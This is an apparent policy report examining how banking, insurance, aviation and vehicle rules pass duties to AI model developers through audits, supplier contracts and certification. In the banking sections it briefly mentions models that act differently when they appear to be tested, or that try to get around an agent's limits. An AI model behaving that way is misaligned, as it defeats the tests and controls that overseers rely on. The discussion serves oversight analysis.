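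Two schemes could strengthen banks' position with suppliers by combining their requests. The roundtable proposed a "common app", a single set of questions that all banks would put to a supplier. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes an independent body, planned with the trade groups, that would help certify whether suppliers meet federal guidance. A developer would then answer one list of questions for thousands of banks. If the list covered a model's honesty or its behaviour under testing, answering those questions well might be worth some investment. If it didn't, a certificate could let the developer avoid them altogether, because each bank would treat the matter as settled.

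### What examiners now ask about AI

Examiners still consider generative AI, even though the model risk guidance leaves it out. By June 2026, their routine examinations included questions about AI, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for their examiners.

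In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what earlier laws call artificial intelligence, so the framework also applies to ordinary chatbots. It is mainly about the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes, and one of its sixteen components covers vendors.

Examiners are to judge a system by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced it is. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This approach makes sense for bank safety, but it directs attention to permissions and human approval, which the bank controls. A bank can lower an agent's risk tier by removing its ability to start payments, without any help from the developer.

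Some parts of the OCC's framework concern the model more directly. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and model risk practices may need to change for models that a supplier updates continuously. A bank acting on both points would want notice of updates and the developer's records of rare failures. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks, so a bank would be requesting these on its own initiative.

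### Direct oversight of suppliers

Supervisors can get around the weak position of individual banks by overseeing suppliers themselves. Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical. The first list, dated 18 November 2025, contains 19 companies, including cloud companies, data centres, network operators and firms that sell technology made for finance (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025). Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on it (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*).

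No company that mainly develops models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, was on that first list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but the authorities chose them for the cloud services that banks depend on. Google's designated company is its European cloud subsidiary, which sells access to Gemini but does not train it.

The selection method partly explains the result. The authorities began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A bank that uses Claude through Amazon has its contract with Amazon, so many banks could come to rely on one developer's model while the registers mostly showed cloud companies. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* explains that the authorities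 also consider how easily firms could replace a supplier. The case for designating any one developer is weaker if banks can switch models in a few weeks. The authorities must update the list every year, so a developer could still be added as banks use AI for more of their work.

A designated supplier gets a lead overseer, one of the three authorities, which can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If the supplier does not cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide revenue for up to six months. For a developer with yearly revenue of $67 billion, the figure used earlier for Anthropic, the maximum is about $1.8 million a day, or $335 million over six months. The overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using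 the service. Such orders would threaten a developer with the loss of a whole sector's business at once, while a single bank can withdraw only its own.

The overseer's remit covers the security, availability, continuity and quality of a supplier's services, as well as its governance and risk management. Quality might include whether a model misleads customers. But the law is meant to keep financial firms running through technical failures, so an overseer with limited staff will probably start with outages and cyberattacks.

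Britain has a similar regime for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical third parties. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can demand information from these suppliers, commission expert reviews and restrict their services to financial firms. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. A parliamentary committee criticised the delay and urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers.

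The United States has the oldest power of the three. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal agencies examine certain services that other companies perform for banks, much as if the banks performed them in-house. The agencies do not need to designate the supplier first. They often coordinate these examinations, according to an OCC cybersecurity report (2026). In 2019, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia under this kind of authority.

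It is unclear whether the act covers model developers. It was written for companies that sorted cheques and kept accounts, and it extends to "similar functions". Processing loan files with a model seems similar to that work. The case for coverage is weaker for a general chatbot that bank staff also use to plan meetings, and weaker still for a developer whose model is built into another company's software.

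Support for using the power more widely has grown. In November 2025 the OCC sought information from small banks about essential services, including AI, and noted the banks' weak negotiating position. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) described signs of interest in regulating such services more directly. The ABA Banking Journal reported that the American Bankers Association had asked regulators to examine a wider range of suppliers. When the agencies acted in September 2026, however, they addressed core providers, the companies that run banks' basic account systems. Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026) says these firms are sometimes not very transparent with banks.

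The trade groups at the roundtable suggested that banks report suppliers that refuse reasonable requests, so that agencies could spot patterns and choose whom to examine. They did not recommend relying on the act straight away, because examiners are scarce and the legal questions are unresolved. A credible threat of examination might be enough to change how a supplier answers. Trying this would take little effort, and the trade groups point out that only a handful of model developers matter to US banks.

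### Supervisors and advanced models in 2026

In 2026 supervisors grew more worried about the most capable models, but the contacts that journalists describe were mainly with banks. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese technology, used AI agents for cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank pressed banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack or failure.

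The question about control is the closest to alignment. A bank can answer it by describing what its agents may do and who can stop them, but it can say little about whether a model would try to get around those limits, because the developer has that evidence.

It is less clear whether financial supervisors have tested such models themselves. None of the laws described here gives them a general right to do so. A European supervisor could use the audit clause in a bank's contract, which covers the service the bank buys but not unreleased models. A lead overseer could question a designated supplier. A US agency could try to use the Bank Service Company Act. Otherwise a supervisor has to ask the developer for access, and the developer can choose which version to provide, for how long, and what the supervisor may publish. A supervisor could learn a great deal from tests on those terms, but the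 tests would not be spillover from rules on banks, since the developer would be dealing with the government directly.

Contracts also don't protect banks from one of the dangers that alarmed supervisors most, which is attackers using AI models to hack them. Anand and colleagues report that the security company CrowdStrike suspected a person in China of using a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. A bank attacked this way has no contract that lets it demand better safeguards from the model's developer, and it may not be the developer's customer at all.

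### Insurance: registering outside vendors

US insurance regulators began with the same approach as bank supervisors. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and roughly half the states have since issued a version. Under the bulletin, insurers should examine outside AI systems before using them and, where appropriate, negotiate audit rights and the supplier's promise to cooperate with regulators.

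The commissioners then considered dealing with vendors directly. In 2024 they set up a task force on third-party data and models, which has worked mainly on a framework under which vendors would register with state regulators and answer their questions. States already oversee one kind of supplier to insurers by licensing advisory organisations, which collect claims data and help insurers set rates.

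A register would mainly cover companies that sell models for pricing or underwriting. If one of these products contained a language model licensed from a general-purpose developer, the vendor would be responsible for it, and the rules would again reach the developer only through its contract with the vendor. The vendor might then ask the developer for the sort of documents that a device maker needs. An insurer with a simpler statistical model would not need documents from a general-purpose developer. Regulators also often want insurers to explain each price, so many insurers have good reason to keep language models out of pricing.

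### What an audit would find

Suppose a European bank uses a model rented from a developer to answer borrowers who have fallen behind on their loans. One borrower asks for a break from payments, and the model wrongly tells her that the bank doesn't offer one. The bank treats the service as critical and sends auditors to the developer with the full rights that DORA requires.

After a customer complains about the model's answer, the auditors can find out which version of the model she used, whether the developer had changed it that week, who could read her messages and how long the developer kept them. They can also read the conversation if the developer stores it. This information is valuable, and the bank could not get most of it from outside the developer, but it explains only one conversation. To learn how often the model makes the same mistake, the bank has to ask it the question thousands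 of times in different words, which it can do from its own office.

| What the bank wants to know | What an audit can establish | What else the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read borrowers' messages | Access rules and logs | Very little |
| Whether the service would survive a data centre fire | Backup plans and results of drills | A rehearsal of its own exit |
| Which version answered on a given day | Records of changes | Very little |
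| Whether the developer's published test results are complete | A comparison with its internal records | Agreement that those records fall within the audit |
| How often the model misleads borrowers | Past complaints and samples of conversations | Large tests, which the bank can run itself |
| Whether the model takes more care when it appears to be under test | At most, what the developer has already found | Access to the model's internal workings and reliable methods for studying them |

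Audit rights may be most useful for alignment in the fourth row. Auditors are good at comparing what a company has published with what its files contain. They could check whether the developer ran the tests it describes, whether it ran them on the version now on sale, and whether it left out bad results. They would only need to judge whether the developer had reported its measurements honestly, which does not require settling how to measure honesty in a model. The developer would probably object that such records concern its research rather than the bank's service, and DORA's wording does not clearly settle whether audit rights cover them.

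Auditors would need more than a right of entry to check the last row. The joint cloud audits work because auditors share a catalogue of controls and broadly agree on what counts as passing each one. For example, they can check that a company deletes old passwords within a day. There is no comparable control for checking that a model behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, and if the banks' auditors asked for proof, the developer might truthfully answer that it had none.

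## Aviation: certification and the evidence it demands

Aviation authorities have had an agreed catalogue of controls for conventional software since the 1980s, while banks' auditors still have none for language models. The aviation catalogue covers how engineers specify, write and test a program, and it usually requires more evidence about a supplier's work than device or banking rules do. If any sector regulator could make a model developer open its training records, an aviation authority would be a good candidate.

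### Assurance levels and traceability

An aircraft maker starts by asking what would happen if a function failed. The answer determines the function's assurance level, and the level determines how much evidence its software needs. Both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept the main standard, DO-178C.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
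|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision in the code |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every branch |
| C | Major, with much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a company would need to run the software for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take some 340,000 years on one machine. Regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers built the software.

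Most of that evidence links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose one requirement is that the crew must get a warning when cabin pressure falls below a set value. Engineers break it down into detailed requirements, write code for each one, and test the code against them. An inspector can ask which requirement any line of code serves, or which test covers any requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts as a fault, even if it works.

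### Where a general-purpose model breaks the chain

Neural networks have no such links. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, drawing on their work at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody can match one of its numerical weights to a requirement. Measuring how much of the program the tests exercise also stops being useful, because every input activates all of the network's neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore score 100%.

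EASA's approach, called "learning assurance", shifts the focus of the evidence from the code to the data and training. The company first defines an operational design domain, the exact conditions in which the model has to work. It uses that definition to guide its data collection, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). The company then trains the model, tests it on separate data, and shows that it behaves the same on the aircraft's computer.

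Collins Aerospace has followed a similar path with the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at level D, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the origin and preparation of the training data, the training procedure, and test results. The two then agreed on how to show compliance, and the FAA recorded the method in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle novel questions in individual projects.

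A company that wanted to use someone else's language model would struggle to assemble the same file.

| Evidence | Collins, with its own network | A company using another developer's language model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Can define them before training | Has to define them after the developer has finished training |
| Training data | Can choose and check it for the function | Knows what the developer discloses |
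| Correct answers for tests | Can calculate them with a conventional algorithm | Often needs an expert to judge each answer |
| Path from raw data to finished model | Has its own records | Would need the developer's records |
| A version that never changes | Controls the file | Controls it only if it can download the model |

Downloading an open model solves the last problem, because the company can freeze the file, keep it for thirty years and run it without a connection to the developer. But the company still cannot reconstruct how the developer chose the data. The order of work also remains wrong, because the developer collected text from across the internet before anyone had thought of the aircraft function.

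### EASA's proposal of November 2025

EASA published its first draft AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The draft sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would bring the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. This general framework still has to be adapted to the rules for aircraft, airlines, air traffic control and other fields.

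The draft covers Levels 1 and 2 of the four levels of AI that EASA (2026) describes in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. At Level 1, the system helps a person gather information or decide. At Level 2, it makes some decisions or takes some actions itself while a person oversees it. Level 0 systems analyse information in the background, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. These levels describe how people and the system divide the work, and are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on the harm a failure could do.

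EASA's terms of reference for the rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on the second issue of the agency's concept paper, from March 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of that issue, a company must set quality requirements for its data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and verify that the data meet them. It must document every step from raw data to the final model so that an auditor can trace the cause of a fault. It must also test the model on independent data that reflect real operations, and quantify how much worse the model might perform on inputs it has never seen.

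An outsider can produce that last number. If a company tests a model on 10,000 independent cases, a standard statistical result (Hoeffding's inequality) gives at most a 5% chance that the true error rate is more than about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. The calculation needs no information about training, but it holds only if the test cases resemble those in service and the model has not seen them before. The rest of learning assurance is harder to do from outside. The company would have to go to the developer for evidence of data quality and the documented route from raw data, and these parts of the framework are the most likely to put pressure on developers.

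For now, aviation's AI rules have almost no effect on how language models are developed, because EASA's draft doesn't cover these models. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the draft applies to supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which the system looks for patterns without them. EASA left generative AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, for later. Language models fall under both exclusions, since developers usually finish training them with reinforcement learning. The blog 120magl reports that the draft also excludes systems that could cause a catastrophic failure and systems that keep learning in service.

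Amazon, which develops general-purpose models, was in the group that helped prepare the draft, along with Boeing, Thales and the FAA, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Amazon's membership is weak evidence of what model developers want from the rules, since the company also operates delivery drones and has a cargo airline business.

Comments on EASA's first proposal closed on 10 March 2026. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* reported when the consultation opened that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the framework to each field of aviation. The second proposal had not appeared by 10 September, when EASA's rulemaking manager for AI was due to give an update at the agency's annual AI conference. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had also not yet responded to the comments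 on the first. An airline or aircraft maker therefore has no final EASA rule on AI to show a model developer.

### Language models in the 2026 concept paper

EASA's concept papers come before its rules and set out what the agency expects to ask for, but they are not binding. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of facts and rules.

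It also covers large language models. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that EASA would allow off-the-shelf models, including language models, under strict limits on how critical their function is and after careful evaluation of their performance. The paper excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any task, as impossible to certify at present. A language model could therefore qualify only as part of a system with a defined job, such as finding passages in a manual.

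For developers, EASA's decision to allow language models matters less than its limit on how critical the models' functions can be. If EASA had allowed companies to use a pre-trained model in more critical functions when its developer supplied records of the training data, airlines would have had a reason to ask for those records. With a fixed limit and performance tests, an airline has much less reason to ask, because it can run the tests itself and no document from the developer will raise the limit.

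Another idea in Issue 03 could have the opposite effect. A system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would open more functions to AI. But the company would have to justify the lower level with evidence about its own operations, for example from running the system alongside existing practice without relying on it. The developer's training records would contribute little.

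EASA expects authorities to consider access to suppliers' evidence. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, it suggests questions for early talks with applicants, including what documentation, audit access and test evidence the authority needs, what may need independent assessment, and how developers selected and labelled their datasets. If an authority pressed an airline on these points, the airline could have to go back to the model developer for answers, but the questions are only suggestions, and the paper sets no penalty for a supplier that declines.

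### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA has worked in the opposite order, starting with individual projects and leaving general rules for later. It published a roadmap in 2024 and settles new questions through issue papers like the one for Collins. Its first approvals are to cover models that stay fixed after training and perform low-criticality functions. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA also planned a policy statement for late 2024 that would tell applicants to disclose any AI in their systems or used to prepare their documents, and to discuss it with the agency early.

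Both authorities are helping to write a common standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. The committee drafting it was formed in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments on one draft and a target publication date of June 2026. The standard missed that date, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A supporting volume of use cases is due in mid-2027.

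The first edition will exclude general-purpose language models. It covers only supervised learning on data collected beforehand, and only functions up to level C. The committee intends to add reinforcement learning in a second edition.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency would rather have applicants prove measurable characteristics, such as the expected error, the confidence in each output, and how far the output moves when the input changes slightly. If that view prevailed, a company could do much of the work by testing and would need less from the model's developer. EASA's emphasis on data and process would make the company rely on the developer more often.

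Data completeness, one of the FAA's characteristics, would still cause trouble because it requires the training data to cover the whole range of valid inputs. For advice on cruise altitude, the inputs are a few quantities with known limits, such as weight and temperature, and engineers can check that the data fills the space between those limits. Mechanics' questions in ordinary English have no such limits, so even a developer that disclosed all its data could not show that the data was complete.

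### When a tool needs no approval

Most language models in aviation will probably be used only on the ground, to help people write code, search manuals and prepare documents. The rules provide a way to use them for this work without certification.

A compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a processor, can introduce errors. For decades, though, aviation companies have seldom had to prove that their compilers are reliable, because they test the compiled program. If they want to skip some of those tests, they have to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that they can trust it. DO-330, a companion to the aviation software standard DO-178C, sets five levels of tool qualification. The strictest applies to tools that could insert an error into level A software, the most safety-critical category, and requires evidence close to what the flight software itself needs.

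EASA wants a similar principle for AI tools in airlines, factories and repair shops. In its Asia-Pacific paper, the agency suggests tools with "fully and independently verified" outputs may not need qualification. If staff rely on an output in safety work without such a check, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

An engineer can use a language model to write part of a level A program without qualifying the model, provided other engineers review the code, trace it to its requirements and run all the usual tests. The avionics company then needs nothing from the model's developer. The same could be true if a company used a large model to label photographs of runways and then trained a small network on them. The small network would need the full evidence, but the large model would stay outside the approval because people could check its labels.

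Maintenance is a harder case. Lufthansa Group has investigated a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model under a partnership contract with EASA, and presented the work at EASA's AI conference in August 2025 (EASA, 2025). A hypothetical assistant of this kind shows where checking works and where it fails.

An aircraft lands with a warning about a valve that supplies hot air from the engine. The assistant reads the fault message and the repair history, and suggests that a sensor has failed. The mechanic runs the test prescribed in the approved manual, confirms that the sensor is faulty, and replaces it. The manual and the test are independent of the assistant, so a wrong suggestion would only have wasted some time. The airline could argue that, under EASA's principle, the assistant needs no qualification.

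Now suppose the assistant summarises the procedure, and the mechanic works from a summary that leaves out a second possible cause, a cracked duct. The mechanic can check every sentence on the screen and still miss the duct, because the error is an omission. The airline would have to make mechanics work from the manual itself or qualify the assistant.

People also check less carefully once they trust a system. If the assistant names the wrong cause in 500 of 10,000 faults and mechanics catch 95% of those errors, 25 get through. If a better model is wrong only 200 times but mechanics have come to trust it and catch only 80% of its errors, 40 get through, so maintenance gets worse even though the model has improved. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

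The airline can deal with most of this alone. It can have the assistant show the original manual page instead of a summary, require a physical test before any repair, and occasionally insert known faults to check whether mechanics still notice mistakes. It mainly needs the developer to provide a stable version and keep its repair records confidential, which many other business customers also want. An assistant that flagged its guesses would help mechanics decide what to check most carefully, but a company that verifies every output gets no regulatory credit for choosing a model that does this.

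EASA is still working on AI tools, separately from the draft rules. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists troubleshooting support among the uses the agency is following. If EASA reads "fully and independently" strictly, many assistants would need qualification and airlines would turn to developers for evidence, while a loose reading would allow almost any tool as long as someone signs for the result.

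### What happened with operating systems

Aviation has faced this choice before with operating systems, which are also general-purpose products. An operating system runs many different programs, usually comes from an outside supplier, and can cause every program that depends on it to fail. An operating system that runs a level A function needs level A evidence.

Windows and Linux could not provide the evidence that certification demands, because they contain tens of millions of lines of code that engineers wrote without tracing each line to an aviation requirement. Specialist suppliers built separate products instead. Green Hills Software sells INTEGRITY-178, Lynx sells LynxOS-178, and Wind River sells VxWorks 653 alongside the ordinary VxWorks that runs industrial machines. The aviation products keep each program in its own partition, with fixed memory and processor time, so that a failure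 in one does not spread to the others. The suppliers also sell the requirements, tests and results that an aircraft maker has to show the authorities. In 2004 the FAA set out how a supplier could have such evidence accepted once and reused in later projects, an arrangement with the same purpose as the FDA's device master file.

These are sector editions, and suppliers made them because certifying a small system cost far less than rebuilding a large one.

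Airlines adopted general-purpose systems anyway, in places where little depended on them. Linux and Android run seatback screens. Pilots read charts on iPads, which airlines may use for functions whose failure would have at most a minor effect. The airline has to show that the tablet stays charged and securely mounted, and that the crew can manage without it. Apple did not have to certify its operating system, and cockpit iPads run the same one as other iPads.

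SQLite, a free database program found in practically every smartphone, is one exception. Its tests meet the level A coverage requirement of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Its creator, Richard Hipp, has said that he learned of the standard while working with the avionics company Rockwell Collins, and he spent about a year writing the tests. The standard thereby improved a product that billions of people use, but no aviation authority required him to meet it. SQLite was also small enough for a few people to test thoroughly, and better testing had no downside for its other users.

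### Whether language models will follow

Aviation will probably adopt language models the way it adopted the iPad. Airlines and manufacturers will use them only where a person checks the work or where a failure matters little, and the models' developers will have to do little more than Apple did.

The same developers are less likely to produce the equivalent of a certified operating system. Wind River could write a small system with the functions an aircraft needs, but nobody knows how to cut a language model down to the parts that serve a requirement. A company that wants a neural network in a critical function would do better to train a small one on its own data, as Collins did. Developers also have little commercial reason to try. Airbus and Boeing together deliver fewer than 2,000 airliners a year, and an airliner can stay in service for decades, so a developer would have to support an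 old model for very few customers.

The clearest evidence against this forecast would be a final EASA rule, or a later edition of ED-324, that let companies use pre-trained models in more critical functions only with the developer's own records of data and training. Airlines and manufacturers would then have a reason to press for those records, and a developer that supplied them would gain customers its competitors could not serve. If it supplied them in an evidence package for a frozen aviation version, it would be creating a sector edition, as happened with operating systems.

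Changing the shared model would take more. A developer might learn from an airline's tests that its model omits steps when it summarises procedures, and retrain the model for all its customers. Or it might adopt an aviation practice throughout its work, as Hipp did, by recording where each part of its training data came from and what it was for. Either change would count as spillover only if the developer acted because of an aviation requirement. Lawyers and software companies also object to missing steps, so the developer might have fixed that problem without one.

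## Road vehicles: safety evidence from suppliers

The world's carmakers build around 90 million vehicles a year, so a model developer has far more to gain from selling to them than to makers of airliners. Carmakers buy most of the parts in each vehicle, and over several decades they have developed contracts that pass safety duties from one supplier to the next. They could ask a model developer to sign one.

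### Approval before sale, recall after it

European countries, Japan and many others use type approval, under which a carmaker may sell a vehicle type only after a government authority has examined and approved it. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals. The United States uses self-certification, under which the carmaker declares that its vehicle meets federal safety standards and can then sell it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some vehicles afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls.

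Type approval lets an authority ask about suppliers before the carmaker sells any vehicles. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, for example, requires the carmaker to list every unit of the driving system, including software that runs outside the car, and to identify the design methods and tools behind the software. The carmaker may keep confidential analyses on its own premises, but it must preserve them for ten years after production ends and let inspectors examine them.

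Point 5.7 of the same regulation requires the carmaker to arrange, for example by contract, for its suppliers to run their own safety management systems. These must include documented processes for design, testing, fault tracking and release, and regular independent internal audits. This wording would cover a developer that sold a carmaker the core of a driving system, so the carmaker would have to ask how the developer tests and releases its models.

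US law requires less before sale, but it applies directly to companies that make vehicle equipment, and NHTSA can demand their records. In May 2015, under pressure from the agency, the airbag maker Takata declared its inflators defective in about 34 million vehicles of many brands. NHTSA said in 2016 that it counts software as vehicle equipment, so a company that sells driving software could have to answer to the agency directly. It is less clear whether the same is true of a developer whose general-purpose model is only one component of that software.

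### How a safety duty travels down the chain

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electronics and software in cars. It is voluntary, but the industry treats it as the benchmark for careful engineering. The carmaker rates each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the driving situation arises, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. These ratings produce a level from A to D (the strictest), which determines how much evidence the parts need, as an assurance level does in aviation.

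Suppose a carmaker buys an emergency braking unit from a supplier. If the unit braked hard on a motorway for no reason, the car behind might hit the braking car, so the carmaker assigns this hazard a high level. Before work begins, the carmaker and supplier sign a development interface agreement. It names a safety manager on each side, divides the analyses and tests between the two companies, lists the documents the supplier will hand over, and specifies who may assess the supplier's work. The supplier then passes the carmaker's requirement to its chipmaker through a similar agreement, even if the carmaker and chipmaker never meet.

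The chipmaker signs because carmakers buy millions of its chips. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model offers most customers the same standard terms, which usually disclaim fitness for any particular purpose. The carmaker would be asking the developer to drop that disclaimer, name a safety manager and commit to a list of deliverables.

### Parts made for no particular car

A chipmaker often designs a product before it knows which cars will use it. ISO 26262 allows for this with the "safety element out of context", a part that the supplier develops using stated assumptions about the vehicle it will go into. For a chip that might control brakes, the process is roughly as follows.

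1. The chipmaker defines what the chip does and where its responsibility ends.
2. It assumes which hazards the chip could contribute to and derives a requirement, for example that the chip must detect a wrong calculation within ten milliseconds, at level D.
3. It assumes what the rest of the car will provide, such as a steady power supply and a separate circuit that restarts the chip if it hangs.
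4. It develops and tests the chip against those requirements.
5. It gives customers a safety manual that lists the assumptions. The brake supplier checks each one against the real car. If one doesn't hold, either the brake supplier changes its design or the chipmaker changes the chip.

Suppose a carmaker wants to use a general-purpose model to recognise road dangers in camera images, and asks the model's developer for the same manual.

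| What the manual has to state | What the developer could write |
|---|---|
| Boundary of the part | Input and output formats, and the exact version of the file |
| Computing environment | The chips, software and numerical precision it has tested |
| Function | Only something broad, such as "describes images" |
| Safety requirement and level | Nothing that guided the training, because nobody had analysed a driving hazard |
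| Road conditions covered | Very little, because it did not select images by country, weather or speed |
| How the part fails, and how often | Known weaknesses, but no failure rate that would hold for this car |
| What the rest of the car must catch | General advice to check the output |

The developer could invent a requirement afterwards, such as that the model must report any pedestrian within 50 metres, but it would then need evidence that the model meets the requirement. A model that judged ten scenes a second and misread one in a million would make a mistake about every 28 hours of driving. Most of these mistakes would last a tenth of a second and do no harm, but the developer couldn't tell which ones were harmful without knowing how the car reacts.

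The developer of a language model would have to state in the model's manual the assumption that it behaves on the road as it did in testing, and the developer has no accepted way to support that assumption. A chip supplier never needs to state this about a chip, because nobody doubts it.

An easier option is for the carmaker to fine-tune the model on road images, write the safety requirement itself and test the result. The developer then does not have to write a manual.

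### What the AI standard adds

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming error, but a model can fail to recognise a cyclist without any malfunction. ISO 21448 covers this kind of shortcoming in general, and a newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI. It describes properties of AI systems that a company can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods, such as deep neural networks. According to ISO, it covers AI inside the car and also its interactions with AI elsewhere that could affect the car's safety, so a carmaker can't ignore a model merely because it runs in a data centre.

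A carmaker that starts from a pre-trained model can measure many of these properties on the finished system. But like an aircraft maker, it needs the developer's records to say anything about the original training data.

ISO/PAS 8800 also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI. A carmaker that uses a large model only to label road scenes for a smaller one, as in the runway example from aviation, can argue that the large model was just a tool.

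### Cybersecurity, a duty that did reach suppliers

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, is the best test of whether a rule for carmakers changes what their suppliers do. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says that only a carmaker can get approval under the regulation. But the carmaker has to identify the risks its suppliers pose and pass security requirements on to them. Deloitte's *Cyber Security Management System Automotive Suppliers* quotes the duty, which covers "contracted suppliers, service providers" and parts of the carmaker's own organisation.

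A carmaker that does not meet the rule loses access to the market. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics did not comply. In Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model, a duty on the buyer improves the supplier's work when the buyer faces this kind of threat.

Suppliers changed their practice. CYMOTIVE, a company that sells car security services, says carmakers give their direct suppliers a security concept and detailed requirements to build to. Further up the supply chain, the chipmakers NXP and Infineon had outside auditors certify their engineering against ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard. In January 2025, Nvidia announced a certificate for its automotive chips and software.

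The regulation was only part of the cause. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The industry began work on its cybersecurity standard soon afterwards, years before the UN rule took effect. Regulation 155 probably turned a change that careful suppliers were already making into a condition of doing business.

The effect seems mostly limited to companies that have a car business. Chipmakers certified the way they develop products for cars, which makes this a sector edition. Linux runs in many dashboards, and carmakers have to track its security flaws, but the volunteers who help maintain it have no contract with the carmakers. Red Hat, a software company, sells a separate edition of Linux for cars and takes responsibility for the safety evidence. A specialist company could do the same with a general-purpose model,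 acting as an intermediary between its developer and the carmaker.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two texts have the same technical requirements. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, while a "global technical regulation" is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, including those with self-certification.

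Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

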